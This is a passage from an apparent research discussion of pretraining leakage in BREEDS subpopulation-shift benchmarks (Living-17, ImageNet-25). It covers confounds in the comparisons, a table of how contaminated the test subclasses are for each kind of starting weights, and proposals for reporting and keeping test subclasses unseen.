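Leakage may well explain part of the difference between the 2.3-point improvement here and the 19.9 points that MoCo-v2 weights and linear probing gained on Living-17. But Living-17 has only about 40,000 source images to learn from, while ImageNet-25 has almost 490,000, so pretraining had much less to add there. The two studies also used different kinds of pretraining. To measure the effect of leakage, someone could repeat the MoCo-v2 pretraining without the 34 target subclasses of Living-17, and again without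 34 unrelated classes as a control. Each run would leave out only 3.4% of the ImageNet classes.

The ImageNet-25 comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. One network trained all its layers on 25 broad labels, while the other kept frozen layers that had learned 1,000 fine ones. Freezing is probably not the main cause of the difference between them. Su and colleagues compared the two procedures on Living-17 and Non-living-26, starting both from random weights, and the rise in calibration error for ResNet-50 differed by at most 0.4 points. But they didn't run that check on ImageNet-25. The pretrained network had also been trained on more kinds of some categories, including all four ImageNet-1K bears instead of two.

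Testing a frozen network also doesn't measure the effect of full fine-tuning. If fine-tuning distorts features here as it seems to on Living-17, the drop could be larger than 28.0 points. The result covers only one architecture, and pretraining might help ViT-B/16 far more, since its poor results when trained from random weights are probably due to a lack of data. Su and colleagues list image-text models as untested.

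### Keeping the test clean

The same benchmark can be clean for one model and contaminated for another:

| Starting weights | Target subclasses of BREEDS | Unseen subclasses of ImageNet-25 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | new | new |
| ImageNet-1K without labels | images met | new |
| ImageNet-1K with labels | images and fine labels met | new |
| Full ImageNet with labels | images and fine labels met | images and fine labels met |
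| Web images with captions | probably met, with names | probably met, with names |

One of Wang and colleagues' three models, a vision transformer pretrained on the full ImageNet, belongs in the fourth row, so "pretrained on ImageNet" is too vague a description. A paper should state where the starting weights came from, which images and labels they were trained on, and how many of the target subclasses were among those images. For Kumar and colleagues' main experiment on Living-17, this would be "ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 weights from unlabelled ImageNet-1K, all 34 target subclasses included without labels". If the overlap is unknown, as it usually is for web-trained models, the paper should say so and not call the subclasses unseen.

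Training from random weights is the simplest way to keep the test subclasses unseen, and *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* trained its diffusion models on BREEDS this way. But this excludes the pretrained models that most people use. To test a pretrained model, researchers can pretrain it again without the target subclasses, but they must also remove near-duplicates of those subclasses, such as "laptop" for "notebook".

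Choosing test subclasses from outside the pretraining set, as Su and colleagues did, takes much less computation because it uses existing weights. The benchmark builder still has to check whether any test subclass is a finer kind of a pretraining class, or appears unlabelled in the background of other pretraining photographs.

None of this works for a model trained on captions from the web, because there is no fixed list of classes to check. Searching the captions for "papillon" would miss photographs of papillons whose captions don't name the breed. The best remaining option for unseen test subclasses is probably species discovered after the training data was collected, although someone may have already posted a photograph of one under the name of a closely related species.
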